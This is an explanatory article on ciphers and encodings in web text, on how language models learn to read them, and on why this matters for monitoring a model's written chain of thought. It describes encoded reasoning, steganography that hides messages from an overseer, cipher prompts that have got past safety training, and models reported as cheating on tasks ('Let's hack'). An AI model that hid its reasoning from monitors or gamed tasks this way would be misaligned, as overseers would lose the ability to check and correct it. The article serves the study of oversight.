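# Obfuscated and enciphered web text and encoded reasoning in language models

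## What is coded text, and what would it mean for a model to reason in it?

Coded text is writing that someone has transformed with a fixed rule, so that it no longer reads as ordinary language but anyone who knows the rule can turn it back. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from web pages, which contain a good deal of coded text, so they pick up some ability to read and write it. This is mostly useful. For example, a programmer can paste an unreadable string into a chatbot and get the contents back. But it also matters for safety, because coded requests have at times bypassed the training that makes models refuse dangerous ones. Developers also monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works only while someone can read it.

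### The codes

An encoding rewrites text by a public rule that needs no key, so anyone can reverse it. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed mapping, which a reader must have or work out. The table below shows one sentence in the most common codes.

| Code | "Meet me at the old bridge" |
|---|---|
| ROT13 | Zrrg zr ng gur byq oevqtr |
| Substitution cipher with the alphabet in keyboard order (a→q, b→w, c→e and so on) | Dttz dt qz zit gsr wkorut |
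| Hexadecimal | 4D 65 65 74 20 6D 65 20 61 74 20 74 68 65 20 6F 6C 64 20 62 72 69 64 67 65 |
| Base64 | TWVldCBtZSBhdCB0aGUgb2xkIGJyaWRnZQ== |
| Digits for letters | M337 m3 47 7h3 0ld br1dg3 |
| Look-alike characters | Mееt mе at thе old bridgе |

ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and leaves spaces and punctuation alone. It is a shift cipher, a type that goes back at least to Julius Caesar and is written ROT-n for a shift of n places. Because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, applying ROT13 a second time restores the original text.

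A general substitution cipher can put the alphabet in any order, which allows 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, different tables. The scheme is weaker than that number makes it seem. E is the most common letter in English, so the most common letter in a fairly long message probably stands for E. Even in the short keyboard-order version above, T appears five times in twenty letters, more than any other letter.

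Hexadecimal and base64 work on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, and therefore also on pictures, programs or anything else a computer can store. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard rules for both. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two symbols from 0–9 and A–F. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, treats them as one run of 24 bits, cuts the run into four groups of six, and looks each group up in a list of 64 characters (A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /). For the first three letters of the example it goes like this:

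```
letters      M         e         e
bytes        77        101       101
bits         01001101  01100101  01100101
regrouped    010011  010110  010101  100101
values       19      22      21      37
characters   T       W       V       l
```

The whole sentence is 25 bytes long, which makes eight groups of three with one byte left over. The encoder fills out the last group with zero bits and adds "==" at the end. The grouping makes base64 harder than ROT13 for any reader, human or model, because the characters for a word depend on where it falls in the groups of three, while ROT13 always replaces a given letter with the same one. For example, "bridge" alone is encoded as "YnJpZGdl", but that string does not appear in the encoded sentence.

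Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, has no standard set of substitutions; people use whatever looks right. Look-alike characters are harder to notice. The last row of the table looks like plain English, but every "e" in it is a Cyrillic letter with a different character code, so a search for "bridge" would miss it.

None of this coding is secure encryption. Josefsson warns that base64 hides a password from view but gives it no real protection, and that people have leaked passwords by posting logs of network traffic without realising that anyone could decode them.

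### Where coded text occurs on the web

Posters on Usenet, the discussion network that predates the web, used ROT13 as a courtesy from the early 1980s, hiding offensive jokes and puzzle answers so that nobody read them by accident. Hambridge (1995), in *Netiquette Guidelines*, recommended it for posts that might give offence and suggested it as one way to hide the plot of a film or book. Geocachers, who hunt for hidden containers using map coordinates, still find it in the hints on their listings. One listing, *PGP (Pretty Good Puzzle) Cache* (2006), states, "This is not encryption. This is obfuscation."

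Software produces most of the base64. Older email systems could carry only plain characters, so mail programs turn attachments into base64, in lines of at most 76 characters, and archives of old messages preserve the result. Web developers also use base64 to embed small images in a page's code, so the browser doesn't have to request them separately. Programs that follow *OpenPGP*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, can convert an encrypted message into printable base64, a format known as "ASCII Armor". Much of this material would teach a reader very little about how base64 represents English, because an embedded image decodes to image data and an encrypted message decodes to bytes that look random.

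In security contests, players extract hidden strings from files, often through several layers of encoding. Afterwards they publish write-ups that show the coded string and its solution on the same page. Programming tutorials similarly pair coded strings with their solutions. Spammers favour digit spellings and look-alike characters, which people read easily but crude keyword filters miss.

Coded text is hard to count. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) searched a training corpus for the names of shift ciphers and had to exclude mentions of a gene called ROT2.

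### How a model learns, and why developers read its reasoning

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a common word or a piece of a word. "Bridge" is usually a single token, while "oevqtr", which hardly anyone writes, is split into several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in web pages, books and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to put more probability on the token that actually came next. The same procedure applies to coded passages, so nobody has to label or explain them.

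Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. If the model gives the N tokens of a passage probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). This equals 1 if the model puts all its probability on the right token every time, and 50 if it spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens at every step. Text in an unfamiliar code has high perplexity.

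After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers or with refusals. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning brought the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, to prominence. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the usual recipe for training a reasoning model, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and receives a reward that depends on the answer. This leaves the wording of the reasoning largely free. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic,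 Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes this freedom as an opportunity for oversight. Training penalizes a model for stating bad intentions in its answers but does not directly penalize the same words in its reasoning, so they may survive there. Models that cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A monitor, usually a second model, can read the chain of thought and flag such a passage before the action goes through. This monitoring falls to the developer because users may not see the full text. OpenAI's guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users get only a summary, for safety.

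The case for monitoring also rests on how these models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. It can return to the lower layers only through the output token, which is fed back in as input. A long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. Korbak and colleagues build on this with what they call the externalized reasoning property. It holds that for hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes there.

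The transformer architecture makes working memory necessary, but it doesn't require that memory to be readable. Models write readable reasoning out of a habit left over from pretraining on human writing. A token can serve as memory whatever it means to a human reader, so a model could in principle keep its notes in ROT13, or in a code nobody has a decoding table for. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and call the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile.

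### Four things that are easily confused

Suppose someone has a meeting at the old bridge at six, a 25-minute walk away, and asks a model when to leave. A plain chain of thought might include the line "six minus twenty-five minutes is five thirty-five". An overseer might fail to find that line in at least four ways.

The model might write its reasoning in a known code such as ROT13, as in "fvk zvahf gjragl-svir zvahgrf vf svir guvegl-svir". Fluency learned from web text is most relevant to this case, because ROT13 and base64 appear on the web. This case is also the easiest to undo, since the text looks conspicuously odd and an overseer who recognises the code can reverse it with one command. However, a monitor that only scans for suspicious English words would miss it, and a cipher with an unpublished table would take some work to decode.

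A private language has no lookup table, because its meanings exist only in the model's own habits of use. During training, words take on new senses or shrink to shorthand. Schulz calls this linguistic drift and points to evaluations of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, whose chains of thought used odd terms in non-standard ways. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* also counts compressed ungrammatical sentences, mixtures of human languages and private jargon as linguistic drift. Training incentives can cause this drift. Long reasoning costs money, so developers have a motive to reward short reasoning, and a reward for correct answers doesn't keep the reasoning legible. However, Schulz notes that developers often penalise a model for straying far from its earlier behaviour, and that its final answers still have to be in ordinary language. He separately discusses "alien reasoning", in which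 the words are familiar but the reader can't follow the ideas, much as a layperson can't follow a research proof in mathematics.

Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary, so the overseer has no reason to inspect it closely. The method can be simple. In hexadecimal, "4d" and "4D" stand for the same byte, so a writer could leak one bit with each choice of upper or lower case. Josefsson warned software authors about this leak in 2006. In a chain of thought, the choice between two synonyms might carry the hidden message. Base64 is nearly the opposite of steganography, since it hides the content but makes it obvious that something is there.

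*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes steganographic messaging from steganographic reasoning, a difference that matters a great deal for oversight. A model that already has the answer "five thirty-five" and hides it in a paragraph about the weather is sending a message. A model reasoning steganographically would do the subtraction in that paragraph, hiding each intermediate result in the text and reading it back for the next step. According to the paper, nobody had observed this in a production model as of September 2026.

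Finally, the model might write nothing and simply answer "5:35". A transformer can do a subtraction this small within its layers, which leaves no text to decode. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task models can complete this way, because monitors would have little to catch if models could reason extensively without writing. A model might also settle the answer internally and then write a chain of thought that played no part in reaching it. Some researchers want to remove the need for words altogether. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025), a survey, gives as one motive that spelling out every step in natural language is slow. In one experimental design that Schulz describes, the model feeds its final internal state straight back into its first layer without turning it into a token. Researchers often call this "neuralese", and it requires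 a change of architecture, so a model could not develop it by practising ciphers.

In the sense that suits questions of oversight, encoded reasoning is a chain of thought that helps the model reach its answer but whose content a reader cannot get from the plain meaning of the words. This covers all three written cases. Schulz and *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* both count steganography as encoded reasoning, whereas Schulz and colleagues keep the term for text that is illegible and not disguised as innocent. Under either usage, the model has to use the text to reach its answer. A model that solves a problem in its layers and then writes the solution out in base64 does not qualify, because it has only translated the solution.

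The encrypted reasoning that some companies send to programmers' applications is also different from a model reasoning in coded text. OpenAI offers an encrypted copy of the reasoning tokens so that an application can send it back on the next turn when OpenAI keeps no record of the conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's account of weekend experiments, found Anthropic doing much the same. The blocks arrive in base64, but the company's servers encrypt the reasoning after the model has written it, and the company can decrypt it.

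## How does a model learn a cipher from web text?

A model learns a cipher by learning to predict web pages that contain it, much as it learns French or arithmetic. How well it learns seems to depend largely on how often people write about that cipher. In 2023, GPT-4 could read the three shift ciphers that are most common online, but almost nothing in the other 22. Part of its skill was closer to a memorised list than to a rule, although it could also follow the rule, with many mistakes, if it wrote out each step.

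### Why prediction rewards decoding

Suppose a puzzle page prints "Zrrg zr ng gur byq oevqtr" and, a few lines later, the solution "Meet me at the old bridge". During pretraining, each token adds −log₂ p bits to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. A good model needs roughly one bit per character to predict English, so the 25-character solution adds about 25 bits if the model can't decode ROT13. A model that can decode it can work out the solution from the ciphertext, so the solution adds almost nothing. The saving is proportional to the number of such pages, and for 100,000 pages, a number invented for illustration, it would be about 2.5 million bits.

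Models also learn other skills by predicting text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that learns arithmetic by predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" and learns to summarise by predicting what follows "In summary". A model learns a cipher in the same way, by predicting the solution that follows a coded line.

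When the plain sentence comes first, learning to encode improves the model's predictions of the coded text. Without the rule, 20 coded letters look arbitrary, and the model's loss is around four bits per letter, or 80 bits in total. With the rule, the loss again drops to almost nothing. Pages that contain only coded text, such as geocaching hints, provide less direct evidence of the rule. From these a model can learn that "gur" is common and which strings tend to follow it, as if ROT13 were a small foreign language, without ever connecting "gur" to "the". Making the connection would still improve its predictions, because it could then apply what it has learned about English to the coded text.

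A cipher contains very little information. There are only 25 shifts, and even an arbitrary substitution table fits into 89 bits (log₂ of 26!). Knowing the table would save at least that many bits in predicting four solved copies of the bridge puzzle. But a neural network also needs machinery to recognise the code, recover the letters, swap them and assemble a word. Training builds this machinery in small steps, most of which have to improve prediction on their own. Linking "gur" to "the" helps on nearly every page of ROT13, but learning the coded form of a rare word helps on very few. A saving of 2.5 million bits is also tiny for a training set of trillions of tokens, and the same weights could help predict something more common. One would therefore expect models to learn the most common codes first, starting with the most common words in them, and to learn rare codes badly or not at all.

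### Which shifts the web teaches

Thomas McCoy and colleagues at Princeton tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*. They used C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages, as a stand-in for OpenAI's training data, which OpenAI doesn't publish. They searched C4 for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher", every name from "rot1" to "rot25" with and without a hyphen, and the phrases "the next letter in the alphabet" and "the previous letter in the alphabet". They checked the results by hand, removed false matches, sorted the rest by shift and counted each document once.

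The researchers counted pages that mention each shift, whether or not the pages contain coded text. They had first tried to search for coded words directly, but shifted words too often match other strings on the web. For example, "stop" moved back by one letter is "rsno", and C4 contains RSNO as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. Using the counts as a measure of training experience assumes that examples of a shift are about as common as mentions of it, and that C4 resembles the data OpenAI used.

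The most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13, with 13 far ahead. ROT13 was mentioned about 60 times as often as ROT2 and over 100 times as often as ROT12. These three shifts are common because a shift of one is the simplest way to explain a shift cipher, Caesar used a shift of three, and online forums settled on 13.

The researchers then took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, encoded them with each of the 25 shifts, and had GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 decode them. Each prompt included the shift and one worked example, and the models answered without written reasoning. GPT-4 scored 0.50 or more on the three common shifts and under 0.03 on every other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 0.21 on ROT13 and zero on the rest.

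GPT-4 got 82% of the sentences right at a shift of one and 76% at a shift of three, but only 2% at a shift of two. Difficulty can't explain this pattern. Every shift needs the same operation, and if counting along the alphabet were the hard part, a shift of two would be easier than a shift of three.

GPT-4 did better on ROT-1 and ROT-3 than on ROT13, which puzzled the researchers because ROT13 is by far the most common. They suggested that OpenAI's training data might contain a different mix of documents than C4 does, since ROT13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in texts that explain ciphers. A related possibility, based on the prediction argument above, is that a mention in a tutorial teaches a model more than a forum post does, because a tutorial prints the plain version next to the enciphered one, while someone hiding a spoiler in ROT13 has no reason to. But this doesn't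 fit GPT-3.5 well, because ROT13 was the only shift it could read at all. Outsiders can't settle the question without access to the training data.

Three common shifts out of 25 are weak evidence for a general claim, but other results support it. In the 2024 journal version, McCoy and colleagues tested five models, and four had a spike in accuracy at 13. The exception, Google's Gemini 1.0, scored zero on the ROT13 sentences. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 all did significantly better on ROT13 than on the rare ROT-12. Claude 3 could also read some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it still did unusually well at 13.

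Pig Latin gives a more graded comparison. Speakers move the first consonants of a word to the end and add "ay", but they disagree about what to add to a word that starts with a vowel. In the Pile, another public training set, the researchers found 68 mentions of the version that adds "way", 46 for "ay", 26 for "yay" and 8 for "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing these versions ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 and was higher for the more common ones, even though they differ by only a letter or two in the minority of words that start with a vowel. Frequency seems to matter for reasoning in a cipher too. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al.) finds that models reason better in ciphers that are more prevalent in pretraining data. None of these experiments changed what a model was trained on, so the evidence that frequency causes the skill is indirect. Frequency is still the simplest explanation for why GPT-4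 could read ROT-1 and ROT-3 but not ROT-2.

### When the model falls back on guessing

GPT-4 was better at decoding ROT13 when the hidden sentence was a likely one, even though a ROT13 message has exactly one correct decoding. *Embers of Autoregression* compared three sets of sentences. The first contained ordinary news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the third shuffled the words of the second ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

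Bayes' rule offers a way to see why. The probability of a plain text given its coded form is proportional to a product:

P(text | code) ∝ P(code | text) × P(text)

The first factor is how well the coded line fits a candidate text under the cipher, and the second is how likely that text is in general. For a model that knows ROT13 perfectly, the first factor is zero for every candidate except the right one, so the second has no effect. A model that knows it less well gives some weight to several candidates and tends to choose the more ordinary sentence. The researchers don't claim that a model calculates these two factors, only that its mistakes should look as if it did.

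They tested this by changing one word in each ordinary sentence. The bridge sentence, for example, ended in "owl" instead of "own". In ROT13 these words are "bjy" and "bja", which differ only in the last letter. GPT-4 returned "own". Across the set, both models gave the expected word more often than the correct one.

When the shift is unfamiliar, a model can do little but guess. GPT-4's decodings of ROT-10 were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the right answer, compared with 3.4 for ROT13. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other wrong answers were about codes because the instructions were about codes. In one ROT-2 message, "decision" was decoded as "decryption".

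A decoding test that uses only ordinary sentences will overstate how well a model has learned a cipher, because the model can use its knowledge of English to correct many of its errors. It can't correct errors this way when encoding into ROT13, because the correct output doesn't look like English. GPT-4 encoded only 21% of ordinary sentences into ROT13 correctly, and 11% of unlikely ones.

### A memorised table or a procedure

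A model could decode "oevqtr" as "bridge" in two ways. It might have memorised a table that links coded words or fragments to plain ones, which gives an answer at once but covers only codes it has seen often. Or it might follow a procedure, moving each letter back by the stated number of places, which takes more steps but works for any shift. GPT-4's direct answers seem to come from a table, because a procedure that could handle shifts of one and three would also handle two.

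Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found more direct signs of a table in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They had it encode short texts made of either English words or random nonsense words. At Caesar's shift of three, it encoded 64% of the English texts correctly and 4% of the nonsense. At shifts of six and nine, it got none of the English right. A general preference for plausible English can't explain why real words did so much better, and only at a shift of three, because the encoded output looks like gibberish in every case. Musawi and Lu think the model may have memorised the coded forms of particular words.

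In another condition, GPT-4o had to write out the full table of letter substitutions before answering. The table was correct, but across encoding and decoding the model got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of six and 2% at a shift of nine. Evidently it could write a correct table and still fail to apply it to a line of text.

Models can use the procedure better when they write out their reasoning. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, encoded seven-letter words with all 25 shifts and compared several ways for a model to decode them. The table below gives GPT-4's results, with "oevqtr" as the example.

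| Form of the work | How it begins | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | bridge | Zero at most shifts |
| Letter by letter | o → b, e → r, v → i | 32% on average |
| Letters turned into numbers and back | o is 14; 14 − 13 = 1; 1 is b | Better than letter by letter, highest at a shift of 13 |
| Numbers only, with no letters | 14 − 13 = 1; 4 − 13 = −9, which wraps round to 17 | Almost perfect |

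The last row is a different task, in which both the question and the answer are lists of numbers. GPT-4 did this shift-cipher arithmetic almost without error. In the third row, the prompt also stated which number belongs to which letter, and accuracy still fell short. So neither the subtraction nor the order of the alphabet was the main obstacle. The remaining obstacles are getting letters out of the coded string and back into a word, and the bias towards likely words described above.

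Prabhakar and colleagues described the accuracy that each kind of process would produce. Exact rule-following would give 100% at every shift. A procedure with occasional slips would become less accurate as the number of steps rises. If a model can count in either direction, a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) steps, so accuracy should fall up to a shift of 13 and then recover. Pure memorisation would produce high accuracy only at common shifts. GPT-4's letter-by-letter results combined the last two patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13, where the procedure takes the most steps. Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

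Errors in direction may also explain some of that jump. GPT-4 sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction, so at a shift of 20 many of its letters were those a shift of 6 would give. At a shift of 13, this mistake can't produce a wrong letter, because both directions lead to the same one.

But the written steps contain better evidence of memorisation. The researchers checked whether the letters in GPT-4's steps spelled the right word when read in order, and whether its final answer was right. They tested 100 common-looking words and 100 nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw", for each shift.

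| Out of 100 | ROT-4, common | ROT13, common | ROT-4, nonsense | ROT13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spell the right word | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Final answer is right | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Steps are wrong but final answer is right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |

GPT-4's steps were right less often for ROT13 than for ROT-4, yet its final answers were right more often. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for ROT13 the model had a second path, straight from the coded word to the answer, which could correct for faulty steps. When the model reached a common word despite faulty steps, some of the repair was probably ordinary spelling correction, since this also happened 34 times with ROT-4. Spelling correction can't explain the nonsense strings, where such repairs favoured ROT13 by 19 to 1. Those strings are unlikely to appear in coded form on any web page, so the direct path must have worked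 at least partly on letters or short fragments, rather than only as a dictionary of whole words.

The procedure, by contrast, depended on the written letters. When GPT-4 went through the same steps but wrote an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answers. Telling the model to think of each letter silently didn't help either. This fits the account of the chain of thought as working memory.

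The worked example in the prompt mattered much less. GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained random letters, or when it used a shift of 14 although the prompt described a shift of 13. Apparently the example showed GPT-4 how to lay out the steps, and the letter mappings came from pretraining.

### How tokens make coded text longer and harder

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually splits a coded word into several tokens, so a coded sentence has more tokens than the plain one. "Meet me at the old bridge" takes six tokens if each word has its own. The ROT13 version takes ten if its tokens average two letters. Processing more tokens takes more computation and gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that writes each token correctly 95% of the time would write six tokens without an error 74% of the time, and ten tokens 60% of the time.

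The tokens of enciphered text also don't match up with the original words. Suppose a tokenizer splits "oevqtr" into "oe", "vq" and "tr". A model that answers directly has to recover the spelling of all three tokens, shift six letters and find the token spelled "bridge" before it writes that token. To encode "bridge", it has to start from a single token, write "oe" for the first two letters, and keep track of its position in a spelling that isn't written out in the text. Reasoning letter by letter avoids much of this work because each letter can be its own token, which is probably one reason it helps.

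Tokenization is probably only part of the explanation, however. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 single-token words correctly. *Broken Tokens?* reports that models trained to follow instructions keep 90.8% of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks when the input arrives one character at a time. ROT-2 and ROT-3 both turn common words into unfamiliar strings, so token splits are unlikely to explain scores of 2% and 76%. Prabhakar and colleagues used only words that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens, of three and four letters, and still found strong effects of word probability and of the shift.

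Base64 is harder to learn as a table than ROT13, which needs only 26 entries. In base64, the smallest unit that always converts the same way is a group of three characters, and lower-case letters and spaces alone can form 27³, or 19,683, such groups. The same word also needs different entries depending on where it falls in the groups. *LLMs Understand Base64* points out that neither the tokenizer nor the embedding step, which turns each token into a list of numbers, would naturally do the conversion for the model. A model could memorise the most common groups, but *Base64Bench* found that some models also convert long strings of random characters without error, which suggests they have learned something closer to a procedure.

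### What changed with o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested the model on several tasks from the 2023 study. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

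On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4. o1 therefore did nearly as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 did on the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why o1's accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. The model generates its reasoning one probable token at a time, and if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may favour those that lead to a plausible answer.

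The gap between common and rare shifts changed more. On ordinary sentences, o1 decoded ROT-12 about as well as ROT13, while GPT-4 had scored under 3% on ROT-12. But o1 used far more tokens to decode ROT-12, and on less likely sentences it did worse on ROT-12 than on ROT13. One would expect this from a model that can carry out the procedure at any shift and has also memorised a table for ROT13, which it can use to save work and correct some of its errors. This explanation is inferred from scores and token counts, because o1's reasoning is hidden.

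In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) later reran the most word-like part of the seven-letter test on newer models, with 25 words at each shift. The reasoning model o3-mini, a successor to o1, got between 94% and 98% right depending on its effort setting, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 44% for the largest Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's errors at a shift of ten often came from giving "s" and "t" the wrong positions in the alphabet, which is a procedural slip rather than a gap in a memorised list. By April 2026, even fast models that skip written reasoning could read a line of ROT13 in an informal test reported in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026). No web page would have taught a model a randomly chosen substitution table, and the models tested in *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages from a prompt, could not undo one even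 with step-by-step instructions.

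## How well do current models handle codes they have rarely or never seen?

Models still handle a code better when it is common on the web, but frequency matters much less than it did for GPT-4, which could decode text with its letters shifted by three places but not by two. By late 2024 the best models could learn some invented ciphers from three solved examples. In 2026 the strongest models can solve nearly every problem in a set of programming languages that hardly appear on the web, provided they can run programs as they work. They do far worse when they can't run programs, and weaker models do badly even when they can.

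"Handling a code" can mean three skills. Reading a familiar code, such as ROT13 or base64, means recognising it and converting it with what the model learned in pretraining. Learning a new code means picking up an unfamiliar rule from instructions or solved examples in the prompt. Breaking a code means recovering a message without being given the key, which usually takes a search through possible keys and a way to tell when one works. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another, and they matter for different reasons. For example, people have used made-up ciphers to get around safety training, which works only on a model that can learn a code from the prompt.

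### Reading familiar codes

Models can encode and decode base64 with fair accuracy without using tools or writing out the steps. *Base64Bench* found that they are generally better at decoding than encoding, as GPT-4 was with ROT13.

Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, tried a stranger format on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. They shrank a picture of the jack of spades from Wikipedia to 100 by 150 pixels and listed the red, green and blue values of every pixel, 45,000 numbers in all. They left out the file header, which would have given the picture's width, and told Astra to use no tools except to read the file. Astra answered that the picture was probably the jack of spades, but said it was more confident that it was a playing card than about the rank and suit.

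The missing width makes this harder, because a reader who doesn't know it can't tell which pixels sit above each other. In a picture 100 pixels wide, for example, the values for the pixel directly below a given one come 300 numbers later. Astra might have tried 100 because it is a round number, so Eam and Skye repeated the test with a picture 94 pixels wide, and Astra again named the jack of spades.

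In both replies Astra mentioned a design that repeats upside down, as on a court card. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a picture looks the same upside down, its list of pixels reads the same forwards and backwards whatever the width, and Astra could have noticed this without lining up the rows. The rank and suit are harder to explain that way. But the test used a single, very common image, and raw pixel values are a public format with no key, so the result shows unusual fluency in reading but provides little evidence about new codes. Eam and Skye see the result as a sign that Astra can do a good deal of computation out of an overseer's sight.

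### Learning a new code from the prompt

It is hard to show that a model has learned a code from its prompt, because it may have seen something similar in pretraining or be guessing from the parts of the text it can read. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by comparing two kinds of scrambling. They gave models solved examples of a task, such as shop reviews labelled positive or negative, with some tokens swapped for other ordinary ones. The reversible version gives each word the same replacement throughout, so "love" might always become "today", while the irreversible version replaces "love" with a different random word each time.

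Both versions look like nonsense to a person, and both leave the same words unchanged, so a model that guesses from those words should do equally well on either. Only the reversible version contains a rule to learn. If h gives the right label for a plain review x, and c is the cipher, the model receives c(x) and must compute h(c⁻¹(c(x))). The inverse c⁻¹ exists only when every word has one fixed replacement and no two words share a replacement. The difference in accuracy between the versions therefore measures how much the model learned from the pattern in the prompt. The model could not have learned the replacements from web pages, because the researchers drew them at random.

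They also swapped words only for others of similar frequency, so that a run of common words wouldn't help. Where possible, they chose examples that contained the words swapped in the test question. The table gives the gain from reversibility, in percentage points, with 20 solved examples in the prompt.

| Task (share of vocabulary swapped) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
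| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon, sentiment of shop reviews (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gains are small but mostly positive. On the Amazon reviews, Llama's gain rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty, as one would expect if it was learning the replacements. Extra examples made little difference on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, did better on both versions, but the gap between them was no larger.

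Even a clear gap doesn't prove that a model decoded anything. If positive reviews keep containing "today", a model can learn that "today" goes with the positive label without connecting it to "love". Fang and colleagues looked for decoding inside Llama with the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. As the prompt went on, the later layers began to rank the replacement word above the original. But by then the replacement had appeared many times in the prompt, while the cipher had removed the original, so repetition alone might produce the same result. The study is good evidence that small models can use a consistent new pattern, but only weak evidence that they translate it back. The largest model it tested was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so it doesn't show how well the leading models perform.

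### Inferring a cipher from three solved examples

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave larger models a more direct task in *CipherBank*. Each prompt contained three plain texts with their enciphered versions, and the model had to work out the rule and decipher a new text exactly. The researchers wrote 262 short texts that imitate private records, such as a sentence with a name, a date of birth and a passport number. They enciphered each text in nine ways, giving 2,358 problems.

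Some of the nine are textbook ciphers. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Polybius replaces each letter with its grid coordinates, and Vigenère uses a keyword to vary the shift from letter to letter. The researchers devised three others. WordShift rotates the letters within each word ("Peter" becomes "erPet"), ParityShift changes each character according to whether its code number is odd or even, and DualAvgCode is modelled on a puzzle that OpenAI used to show what o1 could do. The table shows the percentage of texts that each of five of the models deciphered without error.

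| Cipher | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o (August 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 55 | 38 | 73 | 60 | 83 |
| Atbash | 1 | 3 | 59 | 79 | 75 |
| Polybius | 0 | 0 | 44 | 79 | 73 |
| Vigenère | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Whole text reversed | 10 | 25 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 1 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 7 |
| DualAvgCode | 0 | 0 | 24 | 50 | 5 |
| ParityShift | 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 58 |
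| WordShift | 16 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 39 |
| Average | 10 | 9 | 26 | 41 | 45 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o still show the old pattern, decoding a fair share of ROT13 text but almost no Atbash. Atbash is an equally simple substitution cipher and differs mainly in being less common online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 no longer showed this sharp drop, and o1 even did better on Atbash and Polybius than on ROT13.

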